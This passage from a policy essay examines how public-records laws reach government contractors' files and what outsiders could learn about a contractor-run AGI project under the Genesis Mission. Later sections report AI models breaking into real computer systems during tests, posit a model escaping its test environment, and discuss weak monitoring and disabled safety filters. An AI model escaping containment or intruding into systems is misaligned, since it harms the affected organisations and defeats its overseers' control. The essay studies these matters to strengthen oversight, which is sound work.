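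The main weakness of the test is that nobody can be sure how it applies until a court rules. The Tennessee Supreme Court warned that a business does not open its records merely by working for the government, but it did not say how much government funding or control would open them. This uncertainty also left the newspaper with its own legal fees. The trial judge declined to make Cherokee pay them, reasoning that the law was complicated enough that Cherokee's refusal to release the records was not willful. The test would also probably not reach a company that sells the same software to thousands of customers, even if its work for the state mattered far more than Cherokee's.

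Connecticut's Supreme Court had pioneered the approach. Its 1991 decision on the Connecticut Humane Society used much the same factors but did not treat public function as the most important, and the society won. Connecticut's legislature later added a simpler rule for large contracts. If an agency pays someone more than $2.5 million to perform a governmental function, the contract must entitle the agency to copies of the records about that work and state that the public can request them.

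Florida's legislature included contractors in its definition of an agency, which covers any private body "acting on behalf of" a public one. Even with that explicit wording, it can still take a lawsuit to settle whether a particular contractor is covered, and Florida's courts use nine factors to decide. These include whether the contractor works on public property, whether it mixes its money with the government's, and whether its services are an integral part of the agency's decision-making. The Florida Supreme Court set out the factors in a 1992 case, in which it held that architects hired by a school board were not covered.

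### Information held on an authority's behalf

Under the United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000, whether the company counts as public usually doesn't matter, because section 3(2)(b) treats a public authority as holding information if "it is held by another person on behalf of the authority". The requester writes to the authority, which has to get the information from the contractor and release it or claim an exemption. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the act, advises authorities to look first at what the contract entitles them to see.

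Willem Visser suspected that a London swimming pool was reserving sessions for schools that never turned up. In August 2011 he asked Southwark Council for the register that schools signed when they arrived. Fusion Lifestyle, the company that ran the pool, kept the register at its reception desk. The council said Fusion kept the register for its own purposes, because the contract required only totals, and the Commissioner agreed.

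In *Willem Visser v The Information Commissioner* (2013), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commissioner's decisions, ruled for Visser. The contract required Fusion to attract more young people and reduced Fusion's fee if it missed its targets for schools. Fusion's managers used the register to compile the figures they reported, and the council could ask for the underlying records to check those figures. Fusion therefore held the register for the council's purposes as well as its own, although nobody at the council had asked to see it.

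The ICO describes a case from Northern Ireland in which the Commissioner went further. Capita, an outsourcing company, assessed people who applied for a disability benefit, and a requester wanted its internal audits of those assessments. The government department had never received the audits and saw no need for them. But its contract allowed it to make "reasonable requests for information", and the Commissioner found that this was enough to bring the audits under the access law.

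British and American law differ most on whether an agency's unused right to obtain documents is enough to bring them under the access law. Under *Forsham* it is not, but the Commissioner treated even a vague right as enough. On the British approach, the rejected applicant for an air traffic controller job in *Rojas* would have had a good chance of getting the validation studies if the FAA's contract entitled it to ask for them.

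The requester usually loses if the contract doesn't cover the information requested. Someone asked Peterborough City Council for the job descriptions, salary bands and number of staff in its purchasing service, which Serco ran. The council had left Serco to decide how many people to employ and what to pay them, so the Commissioner found that Serco held the information for itself.

Subcontracting makes records harder to reach. In *Andrew Peter McCartney v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal considered a request for the number of parking charges issued at a hospital in Coventry. The hospital trust had hired one company to provide its facilities, and a subcontractor further down the chain ran the parking. The trust tried to get the figures, but the subcontractors refused. None of the documents before the tribunal required anyone to report penalties to the trust, so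 the requester lost. The tribunal suggested that records about one specific contractual duty, such as free parking for disabled people, might be held for the trust, so a narrower request might have done better.

The same rule has kept safety information, as well as parking figures, from the public. *Housing Associations and Public Contractors* (Parallel Parliament, 2019) reproduces a debate in which Andy Slaughter, a Labour member of Parliament, described a refused request for information about fire safety defects in a hospital's scanner room. The hospital had no right to the information under its contract either. After the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, the organization that had managed the building refused to release a consultant's 2005 report on its failure to maintain the emergency lighting, arguing that the act did not cover the organization.

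Slaughter also explained why a common contract clause has little effect. Contractors often promise to help an authority meet its duties under the act, but those duties cover only information that the contractor holds on the authority's behalf, and the clause doesn't specify which information that is.

Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, asked Parliament to change the law in January 2019. In her report, quoted in Statewatch's *Outsourcing Oversight?*, she called the law "not fit for purpose" when the government was spending £284 billion a year with outside suppliers, almost a third of its total expenditure. According to PublicTechnology's *ICO calls for outsourcers to adhere to FOI rules* (2019), one of her examples was that the public could not get hospital fire safety surveys by Carillion, a large contractor that had since collapsed.

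Denham recommended that ministers use section 5 of the act, which lets them designate a contractor as a public authority if it provides a service that is a public authority's own function. Slaughter told Parliament that, as far as he could see, ministers had never done so. He had proposed a bill, which never became law, to add a term to every public service contract, including existing ones, making all information about the contract's performance available through the authority. The bill would also have covered subcontracts, so it might have made the Coventry parking figures available.

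The government turned down most of Denham's proposals that April. In *Letter to ICO from MfC*, Smith (2019), the responsible minister, pointed out that under official guidance, authorities should already agree with each contractor what information it held on their behalf and list it in the contract. He also promised to publish three performance indicators for each of the government's most important contracts. The list is sensible, but the authority and contractor who write it are the ones a later disclosure could embarrass. Performance indicators cannot replace documents, because officials choose them before anyone knows what will go wrong.

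### A duty to write access into the contract

Section 6C of Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 requires agencies to "take contractual measures" so that they receive a contractor's documents when someone asks for them. The duty has applied since November 1, 2010, and extends to subcontractors, according to *Documents held by government contractors* (2010), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. The office also publishes a model clause that agencies can copy.

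Section 6C lets a member of the public start the process, which is an advantage over leaving officials to decide when to use their rights. A British parliamentary committee found that only a third of government contracts let departments inspect the contractor's accounts, and that departments rarely used that right when they had it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Extend FOI to public contracts with private providers, say MPs*. The closest US federal equivalents are the Shelby Amendment, which covers some research data, and the Energy Department's rule on government-owned records.

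Section 6C covers documents about how a contractor performs a contract, but not about how it won the contract. It applies only to services that a company provides to other people on an agency's behalf, such as finding work for the unemployed. If a company tested a computing system solely for a department's own use, the section would probably not cover the logs.

If the contractor refuses to hand over a document, another section lets the agency turn down the request, provided it put the right clause in the contract, took all reasonable steps to get the document, and still did not receive it. The requester can't enforce the clause because they have no contract with the company. It is unclear what a requester could do if the agency forgot to include the clause, because decided cases on section 6C are hard to find.

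### One industry at a time

Private prisons have been the favorite American example of why public access laws should cover contractors that do public work. Feiser (1999) reported in *Privatization and the Freedom of Information Act* that private prisons held as many as 74,000 state and federal inmates by 1996. The companies that ran them had a financial reason to save on staff and keep their cells full. Prisoners can't choose a different prison, and members of the public can't walk in to see how the prisons are run.

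Feiser wanted Congress to extend FOIA to every private body that performs a government function. He also noted that Nicole Cásarez, a communications law scholar who favored something similar, conceded that it would greatly increase the number of records people could request and that a government function would be hard to define. She also suggested that the laws authorizing private prisons declare the prisons' records to be those of the agency that hired the company. Judges would then not have to define a government function, because it is clear what a prison is.

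The Private Prison Information Act, which Senator Joseph Lieberman and Representative Tim Holden introduced in Congress in 2007, would have required companies that held federal prisoners to give the public the same information that federal prisons must. Later versions would have treated records about the companies' facilities as agency records even if only the companies had them.

None of those bills became law or reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so there is no roll call showing who opposed them. The prison companies lobbied against them. That probably mattered a good deal, since a few companies had a lot to lose, while the main beneficiaries would have been prisoners, their families and reporters, who have little influence in Congress. Congress also didn't need to pass the bills to keep the prisons running, which may have hurt their chances.

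The Scottish government used a power like section 5 to bring the companies that run its prisons, and their subcontractors, under the Scottish access law. In England, according to Parallel Parliament, someone asked how many attacks had taken place at a privately run prison in Birmingham and was not given the figures, because only the contractor, G4S, had them.

This approach leaves out every other industry, and it can go out of date. In 2022 the federal Bureau of Prisons moved its last inmates out of privately run prisons, while immigration authorities kept using private detention centers heavily. By then, a law that covered only convicted federal prisoners would have missed most of the business.

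### The case against wider access

Contractors can reasonably object that selling a service to the government doesn't make them part of it. This objection is strongest against the Tennessee test. Opening all of Cherokee's files exposed only public work because it had no other business, but the same order against a company with many customers would also expose its work for other customers. A rule that covers only records about performing the contract, like Australia's or the one in Slaughter's bill, avoids most of that problem.

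Some cases would still be difficult. The salaries of Serco's purchasing staff arguably relate to how Serco performed its contract. But Peterborough had chosen to pay for a result and let the company decide how to achieve it, and the council might lose some of the benefit of hiring a contractor if it had to answer for every staffing decision.

The kind of work should matter too. Sekera and Agostino argue that secrecy may do little harm when a contractor mows a public park, but is a serious problem when contractors make decisions or develop policy for the government. This distinction is sensible, but it would bring back some of the uncertainty of Tennessee's test.

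Governments' most common objection is cost. Jeremy Wright, a Conservative member of Parliament, argued that the extra regulation would raise the price of public contracts, which taxpayers would have to pay. In 2016 an independent commission concluded that applying the British act directly to private companies would be "burdensome and unnecessary". But it thought that information about how companies performed large contracts should be available through the authorities that hired them. City AM reported that this was a provisional view, not one of the commission's 21 formal recommendations.

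The commission's distinction answers part of the objection. If the authority handles the request, a small charity doesn't have to learn the law or argue about exemptions. The charity still has to find the documents, which could take days if the request is broad. Connecticut's $2.5 million threshold would spare most small organizations even that search. A company the size of Serco or Capita can't plausibly claim that it would struggle to search its own files.

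Smith also worried that new duties would discourage small organizations from bidding for public work. If enough of them dropped out, the government would have less choice and might pay more. The letter didn't estimate how many would leave or what it would cost, and Wright didn't estimate the rise in prices either. One could look for these effects by comparing bids for Australian contracts before and after November 2010, or for prison contracts in Scotland and England. Tennessee still hires the company that lost to Friedmann, now called CoreCivic, which suggests that a large contractor can tolerate public access but gives little evidence about whether a charity with six employees could.

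The trade secrets argument is weaker because laws that widen access normally keep their exemptions. In *London Borough of Hillingdon v The Information Commissioner*, the First-tier Tribunal let a council withhold the amount a leisure contractor owed it each year, along with other commercial terms. An Australian decision published on Right to Know, a website for public requests, protected documents about a supplier's software because a competitor could easily have used them to copy the software. American companies have even stronger protection after *Argus Leader*.

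A company might still worry that an official who doesn't understand its technology will release something valuable by mistake. The usual safeguard is to notify the company and let it object before the release, as American agencies already must.

Exemptions also protect classified information, so wider access wouldn't automatically release any. A better security argument against wider access is that if an agency has to collect a contractor's files before deciding what to release, more people handle them and copies could be stolen from more places. The agency could reduce that risk by reviewing the most sensitive files at the contractor's site. FOIA already applies to prisons the government runs itself, even though a guard schedule or floor plan could help someone escape from one just as it could from a contractor-run prison.

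## What the public could learn about a contractor-run AGI project

The federal government has not announced a project to build AGI. Its closest program is the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department pairs the national laboratories with leading American AI companies. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, mainly to speed up scientific research. But the department's template funding agreement also mentions "self-improving AI models", and such a project could easily start with the same laboratories, companies and contracts. Those contracts are the best available evidence of what outsiders could find out about an AGI project.

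### How the Genesis Mission works

The Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories. The Department of Energy announced in July that all 17 belong to the mission's consortium, along with five nuclear weapons plants and sites. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 70 organizations were taking part by November.

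Companies have promised to donate $2.5 billion, mostly in computing power and access to their models. Anthropic, for example, said it would supply its Claude models and a team of engineers to build AI agents for the laboratories (EnergyNow, 2025). The audit clauses that the law requires in many procurement contracts don't automatically apply to donations, so someone has to write them into the gift agreement.

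The first agreements were memorandums of understanding, which usually record what two sides hope to do together. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names the signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI describes its memorandum as an agreement to explore further collaboration. FedScoop reports that Radical AI, a smaller company, "went back and forth" to customize its own, so one memorandum may not show what the others contain. Because the department signed them all, a reporter who requests them should at least be able to show easily that they are agency records.

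Executive Gov reports that the mission also uses CRADAs, other transactions and a partnership intermediary, an outside organization that connects the government with companies. The intermediary, TechWerx, administers the consortium. RTI International, the research institute that manages TechWerx, says the consortium will have a working group on developing and validating AI models. If RTI kept the only minutes of that group's meetings, a requester would have to prove that the department controlled them.

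The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of blank agreements for one round of Genesis funding, contains the most detailed terms. A company that wins funding signs an other transaction with the department. If it works with a national laboratory, it can also sign a "Bridge Agreement" with the laboratory's operator under the law on CRADAs. The operator's contract governs the data its employees generate, while the other transaction governs the company's data. Logs from work on the same model could therefore have different owners, depending on whether the operator's employees or the company's produced them.

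Some of the contracts are public. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, includes the clause that applies the Genesis terms to the laboratory's operator. A completed Genesis agreement with an AI company is harder to find, although agencies can publish their agreements with companies. NASA, for example, has posted its signed agreement with Redwire, a space company.

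To complete the first milestone in the sample agreement, a company must give the department a copy of its signed agreement with its partners. The company can black out sensitive business passages that the department doesn't need, but the rest will be in an agency's files, where a requester can ask for it.

The sample terms also require some useful safety records. A company must report serious problems to the department as soon as possible, including failures of hazard controls and any incident likely to attract a lot of media attention. The data use agreement requires the company and the laboratory to keep enough training and evaluation logs to reproduce results and support safety audits, but it doesn't require them to deliver those logs.

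Under the proprietary version of the terms, a company can mark much of its data as protected, generally for up to five years. It can't protect the summary report, general results that demonstrate breakthroughs, or general data that demonstrate progress toward the department's targets. A failed safety test demonstrates neither a breakthrough nor progress, so the company could argue that it may protect the details. The public might then find it harder to get bad news about a model than good news.

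### What proposals for an AGI project leave out

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It asked Congress for long-term contracting authority, money for AI and data center companies, and high priority for the supplies they would need. The recommendation did not cover public reports, audits or who would own the project's records.

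Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of AGI development within a few years and move the core researchers to a secure site. He put a lot of trust in the country's existing checks and balances, but didn't work out what the project would have to disclose to the public.

It would be unfair to expect a short recommendation or a long forecast to include a records clause, but someone will have to write one eventually. Officials in a hurry will probably start from an existing contract. Their choice between a national laboratory contract and a software purchasing contract would make a large difference to what the public could learn.

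### Seven records under three kinds of contract

Suppose the Energy Department hires a company to run an AGI laboratory. The company holds a safety evaluation that it has also delivered to the department, the raw test transcripts, an internal email about an incident, a letter to its corporate board, a subcontract with a model developer, the training logs, and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves.

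Under a management and operating contract, the company runs a government-owned site and the standard records clause applies. In a commercial purchase, the company works from its own site and sells the department a service on roughly the same terms it offers other customers. Under an other transaction agreement or a CRADA, the company develops the model on terms similar to the proprietary Genesis terms.

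In the table, "settled" means a statute, regulation, standard contract term or appeals court decision answers the question fairly directly. "Inferred" means the answer is a prediction from those sources. "Out of reach" means a FOIA request would probably fail because the item is not an agency record.

| Item | Management and operating contract | Commercial service purchase | Other transaction or CRADA | Likely exemptions |
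|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered safety evaluation | Government-owned and in the department's files. Public can request it (settled). | Company-owned, but the department has a copy. Public can request it if officials use it (settled). | Same as for a commercial purchase (settled). | 1, 3, 4 |
| Raw test transcripts | Government-owned. Public can request them from the department, unless only the operator has them and it certifies commercial harm (settled). | Company-owned and company-held. Out of reach (settled), unless officials directed the tests or used the transcripts (inferred). | Same as for a commercial purchase. | 1, 3, 4 |
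| Internal email about an incident | Government-owned if it stayed on site, company-owned if it went to headquarters or into an employee-concern file (inferred). | Company-owned and company-held. Out of reach (settled). | Out of reach (settled), but public can request any incident report the company sent the department (inferred). | 1, 4, personal privacy |
| Letter to the corporate board | Company-owned. Out of reach (settled). | Out of reach (settled). | Out of reach (settled). | 4 |
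| Subcontract with a model developer | Company-owned procurement record. Out of reach, except for some financial records (settled). | Out of reach (settled). | Public can request the department's copy if the subcontract counts as a project agreement (inferred). | 4 |
| Training logs | Same as for the transcripts (settled). | Company-owned and company-held. Out of reach (settled). | Company must keep them. Out of reach unless officials obtain or use them (inferred). | 1, 3, 4 |
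| Model weights | Government-owned if they are a record and the operator's staff trained the model (inferred). | Company-owned and company-held. Out of reach (settled). | Owner depends on who trained the model and what the parties negotiated (settled). Out of reach unless they agree to release them (inferred). | 1, 3, 4 |
| **Auditors' access to the seven items** | Inspector general and GAO can probably see all seven, though a claim of legal privilege might protect the email (inferred). | Inspector general can subpoena whatever is relevant to an audit of the department's program (settled). GAO probably can't see the board letter, or logs from before the sale (inferred). | Both can see any of the company's records that are pertinent to the research (settled under the Genesis terms). | Exemptions don't bind auditors |

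The contract's effect is clearest for the raw transcripts. Under the laboratory contract, the public can request them even if no official has seen them. Under the other two contracts, a reporter would have to prove that the agency had constructive control of the same transcripts. A lawsuit would have the best chance in Washington because of *Burka* and the Oak Flat ruling.

The laboratory contract gives the public less access than it appears to, because a company that hopes to sell its AGI system would have a reason to certify commercial harm for almost every transcript and training log that the department hadn't collected.

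It is harder to say who would own an internal email in which an engineer reports that a model escaped its test environment. The government would own the email if it went to a colleague at the laboratory, but probably not if it went to the company's headquarters or became part of a formal complaint. The public could therefore have the most trouble getting emails about the most serious concerns.

The subcontract is the only item that the public might get more easily under an other transaction than at a national laboratory. At a laboratory, the subcontract would belong to the operator as a procurement record. After the moon reactor decision, the operator might claim the model developer's test results as procurement records too. Under the Genesis terms, the department gets a copy of the agreement between a company and its partners, though a routine subcontract for services might not count as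 such an agreement.

Auditors could see more than the public under all three contracts. The Genesis terms give the department, its inspector general and GAO "unrestricted access" to pertinent records for audits, after written notice. That is better for GAO than the Department of War's rules on other transactions. However, the access article names only the company that receives the award. The agreement requires that company to pass some duties on to its subcontractors, including export restrictions and access for site visits, but it doesn't clearly require them to allow audits of their records.

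### Whether model weights are a record

FOIA covers information in any format, including electronic ones, but it isn't clear whether a computer program counts as a record. In *Gilmore*, the case about Sandia's video conferencing software, Judge Orrick held that the program wasn't an agency record, partly because it revealed nothing about how the Energy Department was organized or made decisions. A federal judge in Washington had ruled the other way on programs that researchers wrote to analyze a particular set of government data, in the 1993 case *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. HHS*.

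Orrick's reason is weaker now, because the Tenth Circuit rejected that limit on FOIA in 2011. Weights also seem more like a record than most software does, because they store what a model learned from its training data. The Department of Energy's sample data use agreement defines data as "recorded information" and lists weights as an example. That definition doesn't bind a court interpreting FOIA, but it would make it awkward for the department to argue that weights aren't records.

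A requester who won this argument would usually still not get the weights. Anyone who had them could copy the whole system and remove its safeguards, so the department would have strong grounds for claiming Exemption 1 if it had classified them, or Exemption 4 if they belonged to the company. The argument matters more for old or less capable models, and for weights that the government paid for and has no good reason to keep secret.

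The government can also publish a model's weights. The sample Bridge Agreement for open research requires the parties to release the finished model, including its weights and source code, under an open-source license. The Department of Energy is developing a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee and intends to make its weights public, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Even then, the public might be able to download the model but not see the emails and test transcripts from its development.

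### Does using a contractor leave the public knowing less?

The public would arguably know less about an AGI project run by a contractor than about one run by federal employees, unless other sources supplied the missing information. The most revealing records, such as failed tests and frank emails, will mostly stay with the company. FOIA won't cover them unless the contract makes them government property or officials take enough interest in them. Auditors can read them, but the public learns only what the auditors publish.

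Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later widened its search to about 481 million. In a contractor-run AGI project, no government office would routinely ask for copies of that many transcripts, so almost all the evidence would stay on the company's servers.

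But the public might not learn much more if federal employees ran the project in secret. Test results that show how to attack a power grid would probably be classified whoever ran the tests, and Exemption 1 would protect them. Using a contractor makes the most difference for unclassified records, which could be a large share of the total, since the department intends the work under its sample Genesis agreement to be unclassified and publicly releasable.

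Even a secret federal document is easier to learn about than a contractor's private one. In *Protect Democracy*, the government withheld every page, but it still listed the records and has to justify its exemptions in court. If a record belongs to a contractor and no official has used it, the department can say it has no such record.

The claim that FOIA doesn't reach the contractor's files is right about commercial purchases and mostly right about other transaction agreements, but it is much weaker for a management and operating contract. Under that contract, the government would normally own four of the seven items in the table, or five if the weights are a record and the operator's staff trained the model. The operator could still keep several of these private by using its right to certify commercial harm, so a good ownership clause would close most of the gap in public access only if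 that right were limited.

An inspector general's findings can be blunt and detailed, and the public can request the inspector general's files under FOIA. Congress can also hold a public hearing about an unpublished audit. But all of these depend on someone in government first deciding to investigate, whereas a FOIA request lets an outsider choose what to ask about.

If the alternative to a government project is the same company building AGI with private money, the public might learn more from even a weak contract, because it would at least create invoices, progress reports and emails in a federal office. A private AI laboratory with no government contract has no general duty to answer FOIA requests through an agency, and an inspector general can demand its files only if they bear on a federal program.

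A contract can also make a company say less. Under the Genesis terms, a company needs the department's approval for press releases about the work, which the department can't unreasonably withhold. Companies and laboratories must also review each other's publications in advance. These are ordinary precautions, but a company that used to announce its own failures might find it easier to say nothing if a government partner could object.

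### What companies and outside reviewers disclose

Many AI companies voluntarily publish a system card with each new model, describing its abilities, its safety tests and the problems the company found. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report, which covers some unreleased models as well. The sample Genesis data use agreement requires a card only for released models, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a card.

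These documents can be surprisingly candid. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for about eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A FOIA requester could not have forced the company to reveal this. But the company chose what to include, and readers could not check what it had left out.

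Outside reviewers can check some of what an AI company doesn't publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

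The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was valuable for readers to know, but they couldn't judge the examples themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. However, they worked only from the internal report and didn't investigate the company's systems or files.

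METR had more access for a study it published in November, but it could share less of the evidence with readers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table works somewhat like a Vaughn index, except that nobody can ask a judge to review the company's reasons for the redactions.

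The public and private versions can differ in small but important ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below double and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Both statements may be accurate, but a reader of the public version would probably have been more certain that the speedup was less than double.

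Outside review can uncover new problems too. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first scan for break-ins had missed some transcripts, and those transcripts led it to the fourth incident. An auditor or a determined requester might prompt similar discoveries at a government laboratory, since people often find mistakes when they have to prepare their files for someone else.

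Voluntary disclosure fills part of the gap, sometimes with information that no FOIA request would have produced. It is less dependable than a legal right, because a company can stop disclosing, limit the next reviewer's access or publish findings after the public has stopped paying attention. A contract could make disclosure more dependable by requiring the company to continue outside reviews when it starts working for the government.

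The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a promise of outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31. The companies would presumably receive the auditors' reports first, since they are doing the hiring. If no agency received a copy, the public could not use FOIA to get one.

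If a company gave its report to an office that FOIA covers, such as the Energy Department, the public could request it, though the office might withhold it under Exemption 4. If officials only read it on a company website, a requester would have to rely on the Oak Flat ruling. The accord would inform the public more reliably if it required each auditor to publish a summary and say whether the company had removed anything important.

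### Contract terms that would tell the public more

The simplest improvement would be to make all safety evaluations and incident records government property, whoever writes them. The clause should cover subcontractors' tests and override the categories of contractor-owned records, so that an email about an incident doesn't become private just because someone sent it to headquarters. It should also stop the operator from blocking requests for these records by claiming commercial harm. The department could still apply the normal exemptions after reading the records.

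Government ownership adds fairly little security risk because nobody has to move the files, and reviewers can read the most sensitive ones at the laboratory. But a request would expose more people to dangerous material, such as a transcript showing how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a tired reviewer might release something harmful by mistake. Companies would also worry about their trade secrets and might ask for more money.

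Requiring the contractor to deliver records to the government would help more, because reporters would no longer have to prove constructive control. The contract could set deadlines of 30 days for every full safety evaluation and a few days for an incident report. Officials would also have less excuse for not knowing about a problem.

Security is a much bigger concern than storage, since every delivery creates another copy for a spy or hacker to steal. Delivering hundreds of millions of transcripts would be a bad idea even if the department could store them. The contract should limit delivery to evaluations, incident reports and the transcripts needed to understand them, and leave the weights and most training logs at the laboratory. Officials could request more logs when investigating a specific problem.

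Audit rights over subcontractors are easy to forget. One outside partner built all four tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, so an auditor who could see only Anthropic's files might have missed part of why this happened. The contract should let the inspector general and GAO examine the records of anyone who trains, tests or hosts the model, and require each subcontractor to include the same term in its own subcontracts.

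An audit requirement would bring auditors and their laptops into more companies. The department could reduce the security risk by using auditors with clearances and having them work on site. A small subcontractor might still find the audits expensive or turn down the work. The public would benefit only if the auditors published their findings or left records that people could request, so it would make sense to combine this requirement with a duty to publish a summary.

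Finally, the contract could require an unclassified public report every three months. The company would have to state how many serious incidents occurred, which safety tests the model failed, what changed since the last report, and whether the full evaluation reached a different conclusion from the public one. Congress could require this when it funds the project. Wilkinson reported that, as of late November 2026, Congress had not passed the Genesis Mission's budget for fiscal year 2027 and the mission's director was lobbying hard for more money.

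Regular reports would give foreign governments and competitors information about the project's progress. Even a count of failed tests could reveal when a new model was ready, especially if someone compared several reports. The department could delay sensitive details or give ranges instead of exact numbers, but too much caution would make the reports useless. An independent reviewer who had read the secret version of a report should therefore sign a short statement about whether the public version was misleading. The statement would reveal very little to a rival and give the public some reason to believe the report.
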